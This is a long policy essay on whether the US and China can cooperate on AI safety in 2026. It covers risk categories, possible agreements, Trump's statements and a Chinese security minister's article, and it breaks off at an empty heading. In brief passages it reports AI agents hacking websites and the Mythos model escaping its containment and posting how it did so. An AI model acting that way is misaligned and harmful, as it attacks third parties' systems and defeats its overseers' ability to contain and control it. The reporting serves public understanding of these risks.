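# Whether the United States and China can cooperate on AI safety under Trump and Xi

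## The risks, the possible agreements and who speaks for each side

The United States and China build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and both governments treat the technology as central to their rivalry. In 2026 they also began to discuss its dangers. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May to open a governmental dialogue on AI. In September, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a direct line for warnings about AI incidents. In November, according to the American account of a meeting in Shenzhen, they agreed that humans must have a part in major military decisions. Xi had already agreed with Trump's predecessor, Joe Biden, in 2024 that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little cooperation followed, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China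 to promote AI governance*.

The two governments fear different things. In September Trump called the danger of an AI takeover a hoax, and China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that hostile use of AI threatens Communist Party rule. The governments also use different terms for the technology. The White House said that the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" (SI) rather than AI, and its fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), uses that term. The Chinese announcement of the same results, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), uses only "artificial intelligence". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of any kind, although researchers usually reserve the word for a machine that surpasses humans.

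### Four dangers under one name

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. In 2026 the worry is mainly about agents, programs that carry out tasks online by themselves. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Whether this counts as loss of control depends on how strictly one reads "cannot stop".

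Non-state actors, whether terrorist groups, criminal gangs or lone individuals, could misuse an AI system that does what they want. The standard examples are attacks on infrastructure and help with building a biological weapon. By May 2026, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from public release to keep hackers from exploiting it.

A government can also use AI against another government, in weapons, espionage or attacks on networks. In these cases both the system and its operator work as intended, so a remedy that reassures one side may handicap the other. The Business Times' *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade* reports that shortly before the September talks, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the AI race. Beijing accuses Washington of holding Chinese companies down to build a "monopoly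 of the AI industry", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

The remaining danger is harm to a government's hold on power. Chinese officials call what they want to protect "political security", meaning the security of Communist Party leadership and the socialist system. By that standard, a chatbot that accurately describes a banned subject is a security failure, though its developer in California would consider the answer a success. This concern long predates the current talks. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, writes that China's early AI regulations focused on how AI creates and spreads information online, to keep it from disrupting existing information controls. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, write that the balance between control and growth in Chinese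 policy has shifted since 2017 as the leadership's view of China's technological and economic position has changed.

A single event can fall under several of these headings. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure and asks how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking deliberately. The operator would have lost control of its agents, but the target would have no quick way to distinguish that from a state attack.

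Judging by Bessent's statements, Washington stresses misuse by non-state actors and, since September, uncontrollable agents as well. Beijing stresses human control of AI when Xi speaks to foreign audiences, and the security of Party rule when its security minister writes about AI. *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that in May Bessent wanted a protocol to make sure that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". On 21 September he named uncontrollable agents and "cyber non-state actors" as candidates for a common list of leading dangers, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. Neither statement mentions anything like political security. At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that AI development must stay "always under human control", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*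 (2026). That phrase is broad enough to cover runaway agents, autonomous weapons and chatbots that disobey instructions.

### What the two governments could agree to

The table lists forms of AI agreement by how much they require of governments, from least to most.

| Form of agreement | What each side does | What a side loses if the other does not keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of views | Explains what it fears and what rules it has | Time, and whatever it disclosed |
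| Incident warnings | Alerts the other to a serious event involving AI | Usually nothing it had before, though a false warning could mislead it |
| Shared testing practice | Describes how it checks models for dangerous abilities | The methods it gave away without return |
| Rules of conduct | Renounces certain uses, such as leaving a nuclear launch to a machine | A military or intelligence advantage that the rival has kept |
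| Limits on development | Caps or delays the building of more capable models | Its place in the race |

By the autumn of 2026, the two governments had agreed to exchange views and set up a channel for warnings. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare their best methods for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

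Verification means checking that the other party is keeping an agreement. How much of it an agreement needs depends on how badly one party would be harmed if it complied and the other did not. If American officials describe their worries about AI-designed pathogens and Chinese officials reply with platitudes, the Americans lose little beyond their time, and they can end the talks. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, argues that such talks do not rest on trust at all. He says an assurance that China takes some risk "very seriously" proves nothing, but a few hours of detailed discussion tend to reveal whether the people giving it have thought the risk through. He concedes that this does not guarantee they will act. A well-briefed delegation could presumably also sound more serious than China's laboratories are.

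Warnings need a little more checking, because a government could describe a deliberate intrusion as an accident. The recipient would check such a claim against the traces the intrusion left in its own networks, which it would have to examine anyway, so it would not need inspectors in the other country.

The main risk of sharing testing methods is leaking dangerous knowledge, because, as Sheehan acknowledges, working out how to test for a dangerous ability can come close to working out how to build it. His rule of thumb is to share techniques that improve safety much more than capability. If a measure made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, he reasons, the United States would probably want even its adversaries to adopt it. Where the details are too sensitive, officials can discuss general approaches to testing. A government that receives a test can check whether it works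 by running it on its own models, and it benefits from the test whether or not the other side uses it.

Restraint is different because a country that halts a class of training runs while its rival secretly continues ends up worse off than if it had signed nothing. Both governments know this, so each would want to inspect the other's data centres or, for a rule on weapons, its military command systems, which are among the things states guard most closely. A government can still sign a rule of conduct without verification if it already meant to behave that way. Such a rule records a policy that both governments already have, which may help in a crisis but does not hold back a government that changes its mind.

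Analysts mostly expect the less demanding forms of cooperation. Sheehan thinks binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably out of reach for now and treats them as a bonus. He wants each country to make its own systems safer for its own reasons, with enough contact to learn from the other and see roughly what it is doing. He admits that this may not be enough if the technology develops badly. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Before the September summit, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University asked for even less, saying that Trump and Xi needed only to create political space by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries.

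### Who speaks, and who leads the talks

Trump sets the US position, and shortly before the September summit he said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is". Bessent has been the main American voice on AI talks with China since May. He also holds companies responsible for what their systems do, and he put the responsibility on OpenAI's management after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI tools. The Commerce Department administers the export controls, the US rules that restrict selling China advanced chips or access to them. Relief from these controls is what Chinese negotiators would have most reason to ask for.

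Xi has the last word on the Chinese side, and several bodies under him speak in different roles. The Foreign Ministry states the diplomatic position. Its spokesman Guo Jiakun called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" and asked for a central role for the United Nations, as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports. The ministry also dismissed calls from American technology leaders to slow AI development as fearmongering. The Ministry of State Security, which Chen heads, is the civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence service, so it deals with foreign threats and the safety of the Party. The Cyberspace Administration regulates the internet and leads the regulation of public AI services. China requires companies to register and test their models. Sheehan calls this system flexible and thinks American officials could learn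 from it, though not copy it.

Vice Premier He Lifeng, rather than any of these bodies, leads the talks for China, and Bessent leads them for the United States. The clearest official statement of this came from China's Commerce Ministry on 28 September, and the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reposted it in full as *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果*. According to the ministry, the two men set up the AI dialogue under the existing mechanism for economic and trade consultations, had already held a first session and would hold the next by the end of November. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* gives the same account in English. Bessent's announcement of the dialogue on 20 September, after hours of talks with He in New York, is consistent with this.

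The people who negotiate tariffs also negotiate AI safety. In the ministry's statement, AI is the seventh of ten items, after financial services and before the extension of the tariff truce. This arrangement is practical because the trade teams had held eight rounds by September and the two leads know each other. But it also makes it easy to trade safety commitments for concessions on other issues. Sheehan warns that the United States should walk away if Chinese officials offer more safety only in exchange for looser chip controls, because a government that acts on AI risk as a concession to someone else will do it half-heartedly. For now, the two sides seem to be keeping AI safety and chip controls separate. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that export controls were not on the agenda in the AI discussions, and Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing had suggested in May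 that separate meetings for chips might improve the atmosphere.

### The American lead

Bessent has tied the talks to the American lead in AI. Avcioglu reports that he said in May that Washington could have "wholesome discussions" with Beijing "because we are in the lead", and that he doubted the same discussions would take place if China were as far ahead. Chan similarly thinks Trump's confidence in the American position gives him more room to approve talks.

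The United States probably still led China in 2026, by an uncertain and shrinking margin. Trump wrote in September that the United States was "leading China, and all others", and Bessent spoke of the "number one and the number two AI powers", but neither gave a measure of the lead. The Business Times reported that month that Chinese products were quickly catching up with the American frontier models, the most capable general models of their time. American officials and companies attribute part of this progress to distillation, training a model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities. Beijing calls the accusation groundless. Distillation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Sheehan describes Chinese researchers as highly inventive with far less computing power, and ABC News notes that Chinese models have won users among American companies despite the chip restrictions.

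That matters most for limits on development. A country that is behind has reason to refuse a cap that would keep it there, and the leader has reason to refuse one that lets its rival catch up in secret. This is less of a problem for warnings and talks, although if Bessent means what he said in May, American interest even in those could fade as the gap closes.

### Three questions for each case

The statements and agreements of 2026 can be compared by asking the same three questions about each. Which danger is it meant to address, according to each side? What must each side give up? Can either side tell whether the other is complying?

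The 2024 understanding that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, for example, addresses the fear that a machine might start a war. Both governments could share that fear without agreeing on anything else about AI. Neither gave up much by accepting the understanding, if neither had wanted to let a machine decide whether to launch. But neither can verify that the other complies, because the evidence would be inside the other's nuclear command system.

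## Trump's claim that AI risk is a hoax

Ten days before Xi's visit to the White House, Trump wrote on Truth Social that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a hoax. By the end of that month, he had agreed to a channel for the United States and China to warn each other about AI incidents. Taken literally, his post would leave the two governments little to discuss, because a president who sees no danger in AI has no use for such warnings. So either he meant something narrower than he wrote, or the agreement means little to him.

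### The posts of 14 September

Trump was responding to the American AI industry. On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. Trump first replied in Ireland on Sunday 13 September, when he said people who wanted to slow AI down were a negative force (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*). The posts followed on Monday 14 September.

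Trump wrote on Monday morning that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails*. He said his administration had already stopped AI "people" such as Amodei from doing bad or potentially bad things, and claimed "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". In the same post, he alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and wrote that only China was happy about it. In a follow-up, quoted in Republic World's *'WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!'*, he claimed that the outcry over data centres was happening only because the United States led every other country "by a lot".

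In a post that afternoon, Trump called the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" a "hoax". He likened the alarm to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* quotes the post at length. The same day, he called Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles and put him on speaker. "The robots will not be taking over," Trump told him, as quoted in Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*.

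Trump blamed several groups that have little in common. On Monday he attacked Amodei by name, along with unnamed "Conspiracy Theorists, Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers". In a later post he called AI risk an "AI Hoax" of the radical left and compared it to global warming, which he also considers a scam. The charge of a left-wing plot is hard to reconcile with the concern on the right. The Los Angeles Times opinion column *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn't. Guess who's winning* (2026) says that Steve Bannon, a Trump loyalist, and Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, agreed that going ahead without a plan was too dangerous.

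Trump's argument about the executives also weakens his claim that AI risk is a hoax. He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". But if the rules would ruin these companies, their leaders have no commercial motive for inventing the danger. Vice President JD Vance's suspicion was more coherent. He called the industry's request "a bit of a Trojan horse" the same day, which The New Republic took to mean that big firms want terms that favour them over smaller competitors. Even if that is true of some proposals, it doesn't settle whether the danger is real.

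Trump says only China would be pleased because he believes that whoever wins the AI race wins everything, so whatever slows American construction helps the country in second place. *Trump Tears Into Data Center Skeptics* (Christoph, 2026) reports that he had already claimed on Truth Social at the end of August that China could not be happier about the backlash against data centres. In June, when a reporter asked whether he worried that China was funding the movement against them, he answered "No, I'm not worried about it", according to Prokerala's *Trump dismisses concerns on China backing opposition to data centre projects*. The two positions are compatible, since China could benefit from a protest it did not fund.

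But Beijing reacted to the call for a slowdown with public irritation. Republic World reports that on the day of the posts, China's Foreign Ministry warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times criticised Amodei. Chinese officials might privately welcome an American pause, but in public they were attacking Amodei, as Trump was.

### What Xi had and had not announced

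Trump also wrote in the hoax post that Xi had "just announced" that China would do "absolutely nothing to stand in the way of AI". Stan notes that Trump did not say where Xi had announced this. No reported speech from that period matches this claim. Xi urged countries to use open-source AI at a conference in Shanghai in July, said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and offered to help developing nations build their own abilities, according to The Daily Jagran (2026). He proposed a shared open-source community and a cloud platform at a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies in New Delhi. Xi promoted AI in these speeches, but he did not promise to leave it unregulated.

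Trump's claim most likely comes from Beijing's dismissal of Silicon Valley's warnings, as The New Republic assumes. If so, Beijing refused to join a slowdown proposed by American executives, and Trump recast this as a refusal of any restraint and attributed it to Xi.

Other Chinese statements contradicted Trump's claim. On Sunday, the day before the post, the security minister Chen Yixin warned that AI endangers China's national security, and NDTV's *SICK Conspiracy* reports that warning alongside Trump's claim. Euronews' *Enter the hoax buster* (2026) lists China and Europe among those calling for guardrails. China's registration and testing rules for models do not fit the claim either. Trump's statement was therefore false as a description of Chinese policy, though he was right that Beijing had no intention of slowing down because Amodei had asked.

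Trump's case against limits on AI depends on the false premise that China has none. If that were true, every American rule would put American companies at a disadvantage. But if China already makes its companies test models before release, the United States could require the same of its own with little competitive loss. A defender of Trump could reply that many Chinese rules restrict what chatbots say rather than how capable they become, so they may hardly slow China down. This is a reasonable objection to caps on development, but a weak one to requiring testing or incident reporting.

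### The race, the economy and the election

Trump's most consistent stated reason is the race with China. A closely related reason is money. He called AI and data centres the "Greatest Economic Development Engine in History", bigger than oil or the internet. He also complained that Google was building in Finland because American permits were too hard to get. Google had announced €13 billion for four Finnish sites the week before, but Stan notes that Trump cited no statement from the company about permits.

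Reporters added financial reasons that Trump did not give. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that shares slipped on the Monday morning at the prospect of a slower build-out. The Los Angeles Times columnist explains that a fall in the value of OpenAI and Anthropic could hurt voters through their pensions, because both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, index funds would soon have to buy those shares, and many pensions hold index funds. The New Republic, a magazine hostile to Trump, adds that his 2026 financial disclosures show millions of dollars in purchases of technology shares, including Nvidia and Microsoft.

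According to The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026), AI had also become a liability for the president's party going into the midterm elections on 3 November, because many voters objected to data centres near their homes and feared for their jobs and their children's education. In an August survey by the news site Heatmap, 75 percent of respondents opposed data centre development in their communities.

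These are inferences about motive, and none of them shows that Trump disbelieved what he wrote, but they help predict what he will do. If he called the danger a hoax mainly to steady the market and win an election, he could soften once the election was over, but if he did so because he thinks the AI race decides everything, he would keep to his position.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

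Fifteen days after the posts, on 29 September, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The companies joined voluntarily, and the accord sets no consequences for breaking it, as SMARTmania's *„Dejte manželce pusu na dobrou noc* points out. Trump's decision to sign is still hard to reconcile with a belief that nothing can go wrong, since external auditors are needed only if something might.

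In September, Trump promised an "AI Force" and compared it to the Space Force of his first term, according to Népszava's *Trump megnevezte a Fehér Ház AI-főnökét*. On Sunday 4 October he announced it as the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, in a Truth Social post reprinted in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. Clayton is a lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, and he has experience in cybersecurity but not in AI research, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*.

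The Force's most concrete task is to review how government agencies learn of AI-related breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and other failures, and to recommend how the government could respond better under its existing powers. Its leaders have 120 days to report on risks and opportunities and on what role the federal government should play, so the report is due by about 1 February 2027. This work is useful for cooperation with China because the US government cannot warn other countries about incidents at American companies unless it hears about them promptly.

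Clayton shares Trump's view of the race. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, and he argued that coming second would increase the risks from America's adversaries. On this view, a lead over China makes America safer, so limits on development look dangerous even to an official who takes AI risk seriously.

On 29 September, the day of the accord and only days after his summit with Xi, Trump also said that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. He presumably meant joint rules, since he had just agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel, but Chinese officials could reasonably have been unsure.

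### "I don't mind guardrails"

Trump returned to the subject after the Republicans had lost both houses of Congress. The columnist Ross Douthat interviewed him at the White House on Friday 6 November for the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, which aired the interview that Sunday. CBS News published an edited version in *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026) and a longer one in *Read the full transcript of Ross Douthat's interview with President Trump*. Several outlets' accounts of the exchange on AI agree on its substance.

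When Douthat asked whether Trump would work with Democrats who wanted to write AI safety into law, Trump said he absolutely would, according to Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*. Trump said "I don't mind guardrails," but he did not want rules that put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had none. The Indian Express's *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* notes that the level of safeguards he would accept remains unclear.

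Trump was milder about the danger itself than he had been in September. Douthat mentioned that heads of AI companies put the chance of their technology destroying humanity at 10 percent. Trump answered that the risk was "not nearly as real" as people in the industry claimed, and that it "can be managed". Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026) reports that he said the Department of Justice would manage it. He said officials there had heard that somebody was "doing something bad with AI" and told the man to get ready for jail, and the man had then changed everything. Trump indicated that this was the head of one of the big AI companies but would not name him. Nobody has publicly confirmed the story and no prosecution is publicly known, so it is better evidence of Trump's views on AI risk than of the department's actions.

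He also told Douthat that China was one year behind the United States. This was more specific than his September claim about the lead, but he again gave no measure for it.

The change of tone fits the electoral explanation only loosely. Trump no longer had a campaign to protect, and he faced a Congress that could regulate AI even if he was unenthusiastic. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 5.5 percent on 5 November amid fears of tighter rules, its steepest one-day drop since April 2025, according to a Reuters report carried by the Bulgarian site Vesti. Trump said that same week that he did not mind guardrails, which suggests that calming the market was not his main aim. Only his argument about the race was the same before and after the vote.

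Trump repeated the claim on 19 November at the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Shenzhen, in a meeting that Xi chaired. He said super intelligence was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that required careful management. According to The Daily Jagran, he then said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". Xi had spent the year asking for more international governance of AI, which Trump was refusing.

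### What Trump denies and what he accepts

Trump may have meant his September posts literally. He wrote that "all other things bad" were a hoax as well, which covers every danger, and he told Huang that the whole thing was a hoax. An unenforceable accord and a task force that writes a report let him look responsible while requiring little of him.

But Trump contradicted that reading the same day. In the morning he boasted of having stopped people in the industry from doing bad things with AI, which implies that he saw some danger in it. The boast had some basis. ABC News reports that the government had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models and that the Pentagon had tried to label the company a security risk. The ban suggests that officials thought the model could do harm, although a quarrel with the company may also have played a part. In November he spoke of risks to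 manage and of "bad elements", once to an American audience and once to foreign leaders.

So the record supports the narrower reading, that Trump denies an AI takeover and rejects limits on development but accepts that some harms need managing. Even that reading is too broad in one respect, because the harms he describes in his own words nearly always have a human culprit, whom the government can threaten or jail. He hardly mentions systems that fail or act against their operators' wishes without any wrongdoer. His officials are the ones who address that problem, in the Force's task of reviewing failures and in Bessent's remarks about uncontrollable agents. Threats of prison are least useful against such failures, because fear of punishment cannot make engineers prevent misbehavior they do not foresee.

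Trump's refusals have been more consistent than his wording. From September to November he never endorsed a cap, a pause or an international rule, and he justified each refusal by the race with China. His wording varied a good deal, though, so a more sceptical reader might still say that he has no settled view and tells each audience what suits him.

Trump's position leaves more room for cooperation than the word "hoax" suggests. The two countries could warn each other about incidents and hold talks about terrorists or hackers without Trump accepting anything he has rejected. He could probably accept shared testing methods too, so long as American companies did not have to wait for Chinese ones. He would reject any agreement to hold back more capable models, even if China offered convincing inspections, because he objects to the limit itself. His former AI adviser David Sacks, who repeated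 the hoax claim that week, has a separate objection about verification.

### How long American commitments last

Trump's own record shows how quickly one president can undo another's AI policy. He revoked Biden's executive order on AI oversight when he returned to office in 2025 and didn't issue a fuller order of his own until June 2026, more than 16 months later, according to The Korea Times. The accord and the Force could end just as easily, because companies can stop honouring a voluntary accord and a president can disband a task force that reports to him and his chief of staff.

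International understandings have fared a little better, at least where they demand little. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, said in an interview on PBS that the understanding about AI and nuclear weapons took nearly a year to negotiate, even though it sounds easy to agree to. Trump had strong political reasons to drop it, but by Bessent's account he instead reached a broader one with Xi in Shenzhen about the role of humans in military decisions. The understanding probably fared better than Biden's order because it required neither army to change what it was doing, while the order put duties on American companies. One case is weak evidence, however, and the newer understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA, so a later administration would have no text to consult.

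Laws and treaties would last longer, but they need Congress. A law stays in force until another law replaces it, and a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, with power over budgets, hearings and subpoenas, and some of them want far stricter AI rules than Trump does. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence, as researchers use the term. Trump can veto such bills, so in the next two years Congress is more likely to pass rules on testing or incident reporting, if it passes anything. Even those rules would help with China. If the law required American companies to report serious incidents, the government would still have information to share through the channel under a president who cared less about it.

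The American refusal to accept limits is no more permanent than the commitments, because both depend on Trump, whose term ends in January 2029. The refusal also depends on his belief that the United States is ahead. A Democratic successor might reconsider it, but Vance, who said in September that Americans "shouldn't be scared of anything", probably would not.

Beijing therefore has reason to treat whatever Trump says about AI as provisional and to prefer agreements that work from the first day. The incident channel could outlast him, because keeping it open requires almost nothing of either government and a successor from either party would want the warnings. A promise of restraint would be much less likely to last. China would have to give up something now in return for American restraint that nobody in Washington can guarantee beyond 2029, and that Trump might abandon sooner if he decided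 China was catching up.

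## The security minister's warning about Party rule

On Sunday 13 September, the day before Trump called the danger of AI a hoax, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published a long article on the risks of AI to his country. A New York Times report by Lily Kuo, which Infobae carried in Spanish, described it as the most detailed and senior account so far of the security risks Beijing sees in AI. Several headlines reduced the article to a warning that AI threatens Communist Party rule, but Chen also listed other risks, some of which would be familiar to officials in Washington. Those other risks matter for cooperation because no American government would want to help the Party stay in power, so American negotiators would have little to offer if Party rule were Beijing's only concern.

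The article appeared on the WeChat account of *China Cyberspace*, the Cyberspace Administration's magazine, under a title that begins "Comprehensively Build a Strong Security Barrier for Artificial Intelligence". The magazine also printed it in its eighth issue of the year, according to etnet's *國家安全部部長撰文談AI發展六大風險挑戰，促建立並完善安監平台* (2026), so Chen presumably finished it before Amodei published his call for slower development on 12 September. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) found no sign that the timing was coordinated and noted that Chen does not mention the American proposals.

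Chen opens by asking readers to study eight aspects of Xi's statements on AI, beginning with Xi's view that China must treat AI as a strategic industry (*2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, English translation by Cowhig, 2026). He discusses the risks only later.

### The six risks

Political security comes first in Chen's list of six risks, which the Chinese financial site 金融界 reprinted. He writes that by June 2026 China had more than 500 million users of AI products, who used over 140 trillion tokens (words or parts of words that a model processes) a day. He warns that "hostile forces" and people with ulterior motives produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk, using deepfakes, AI-generated text and images, and automated "water armies", the Chinese term for hired commenters who flood online discussions. He calls this public-opinion warfare and cognitive warfare against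 China. Kyle Chan of Brookings gave the New York Times an example of what officials might fear: a fake video of Xi making an announcement spreads quickly and causes chaos.

Chen also fears cyberattacks on China's critical information infrastructure, the networks that essential services depend on. AI helps attackers find flaws in software, write programs that exploit them and combine several flaws to move through a network. Chen writes that some countries and organisations can already do this quickly and on a large scale, so an attack takes less skill and money than before.

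On espionage, Chen blames both foreign intelligence agencies and careless Chinese users. He says the agencies use AI tools to search the web, sift data and build profiles of people, which helps them collect state data, trade secrets and personal information. The users put sensitive material into foreign AI products. Anthropic had said the week before that the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI had routed its users' queries, some of them confidential, to Claude. Chen also says that security holes in open-source agents such as "lobster", the Chinese nickname for OpenClaw, can let an outsider take over a user's device.

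He then accuses "relevant countries" of using their lead in AI theory, models and computing power to hold others back in the name of national security. He lists their methods as trade blacklists, technology controls, control of industry standards, and closed-source systems, whose developers keep the underlying model to themselves. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* reads this as criticism of the United States, which he does not name, and no other country fits the description as well.

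What Chen calls social governance faces risks that involve no foreign attacker. Opaque algorithms and corrupted training data may amplify existing prejudices, and the misuse of personal information may lead users to lose trust in AI services. When an automated system makes a bad decision, it can be hard to say who is responsible. Chen concedes that laws, ethical principles and institutions often lag behind the technology.

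Chen ends by writing that whoever can use algorithms to see more, judge better and strike more accurately will hold the initiative on the battlefield. His example is the American and Israeli war with Iran, where he says AI was used to combine intelligence, help commanders decide, identify targets, support combat and shape opinion.

Chen worries that outsiders could hijack AI agents and that nobody may be accountable for automated decisions. He does not list loss of control as a risk.

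### Why he names two American models

Chen names Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that cyberattack and defence have entered a new stage. Both are good examples. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* reports that engineers would wake up to a complete, working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) that the model had written overnight. In June, OpenAI made GPT-5.5-Cyber, its model for security work, more capable and less likely to refuse requests, and it outscored Anthropic's Mythos 5 on key tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Axios adds that researchers can find many of the same flaws without such models, so the two models are better seen as examples of a trend than as its cause.

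Access may be another reason. Anthropic first gave a version of Mythos to a consortium of dozens of organisations so that they could find and repair flaws before hackers did. The Council on Foreign Relations names only American members, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. China benefits when Microsoft repairs software that Chinese offices use, but not when the flaws are in programs that only Chinese companies make. Kuo notes that a week before the article, a small team of researchers in California revealed a tool that could take over millions of accounts on WeChat, China's most popular messaging app. A security minister could reasonably conclude that American defenders had a head start.

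Martin (2026) points out in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen does not claim anyone has used either model against China. Chen is describing a capability, much as Western governments do. Martin reports that the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in June that frontier models could reshape cyber operations within months. Reports of software flaws have since reached record levels, but attacks have not risen in proportion. Chen is right that the capability exists, but the surge in attacks he fears had not happened by mid-September.

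Chen also leaves out how Chinese actors use the same technology, and doesn't mention China's own offensive operations, which Beijing routinely denies. Days before his article appeared, Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to search for software flaws. The company said that two of the group's operators were undergraduates at a university in Hunan, and that the group had found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Martin also cites leaked documents that appear to show a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure.

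More surprisingly, Chen also omits an example of loss of control involving Mythos. Anthropic disclosed that the model had escaped the closed environment meant to contain it, connected to the internet and posted details of how it had done so. Chen uses Mythos only to illustrate what attackers can do.

### What he proposes

UDN's *陸國安部長示警AI六大威脅 強調「堅持黨的全面領導」* lists seven proposals by Chen. The first is to uphold the Party's overall leadership, including its control of the internet and data. The second is to coordinate departments better and to make AI security part of security work in other fields.

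Chen is most specific about early warning. He wants a platform for supervising AI security, better monitoring, more research on where the technology is heading, and regular guides for companies and government offices on avoiding known risks. He also wants more research on chips, software frameworks and the basic principles of AI. Lianhe Zaobao reports that he also calls for shared pools of data and a national network that sends computing work from eastern China to data centres in the country's west. The remaining proposals concern law, public education and mobilisation, and international cooperation, which comes last.

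China could carry out nearly all of this without American help. None of the measures that UDN and Lianhe Zaobao describe would slow the development of more capable Chinese models, and the research programme is meant to speed it up. According to Martin, when Chen writes about other countries, he calls AI an "international public good" and says it should help developing nations catch up. He sounds more like he is competing with the United States for partners than preparing a joint safety project with it.

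### Whether Beijing sees AI itself as the threat

In the original Chinese, Chen's first warning is about hostile forces and people with ulterior motives abusing AI. Bloomberg's wording, "abusive use of AI by adversaries", is closer to this than the most common summary of the article, which is that AI threatens Party rule. World Journal's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治* goes furthest, with a headline saying that AI itself could become a foreign force, although the report underneath describes AI as a tool that such forces could use. Even Martin introduces the warning as one about the technology "directly threatening our political security".

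"Party rule" is a fair interpretation, because Chen says the abuse threatens political security, along with institutional and ideological security. The State Council, China's cabinet, set out the doctrine in its 2025 white paper *新时代的中国国家安全*, where one heading puts political security first.

But Chen's phrase "people with ulterior motives" is broad. He doesn't specify their nationality, so they could include a Chinese citizen who makes a satirical video of an official. He also lists "harmful information" separately from rumours, and harmful information can be true. His sentence therefore gives the ministry grounds to act against domestic critics, though a foreign reader may picture a hostile intelligence service forging a speech.

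Whether Chen blames AI or the people who abuse it affects what China would want from an agreement. A government that saw the technology itself as the danger would have reason to slow it down everywhere, including at home. If the danger is abuse, a government can do what Chen recommends, which is to build AI as fast as it likes and police who uses it. Like Trump, he says little about AI systems that fail without anyone misusing them. The main exception is his passage on social governance, where biased algorithms and outdated laws cause unintended trouble, but he does not present that trouble as a threat to the Party.

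### Whether Beijing mainly fears American misuse

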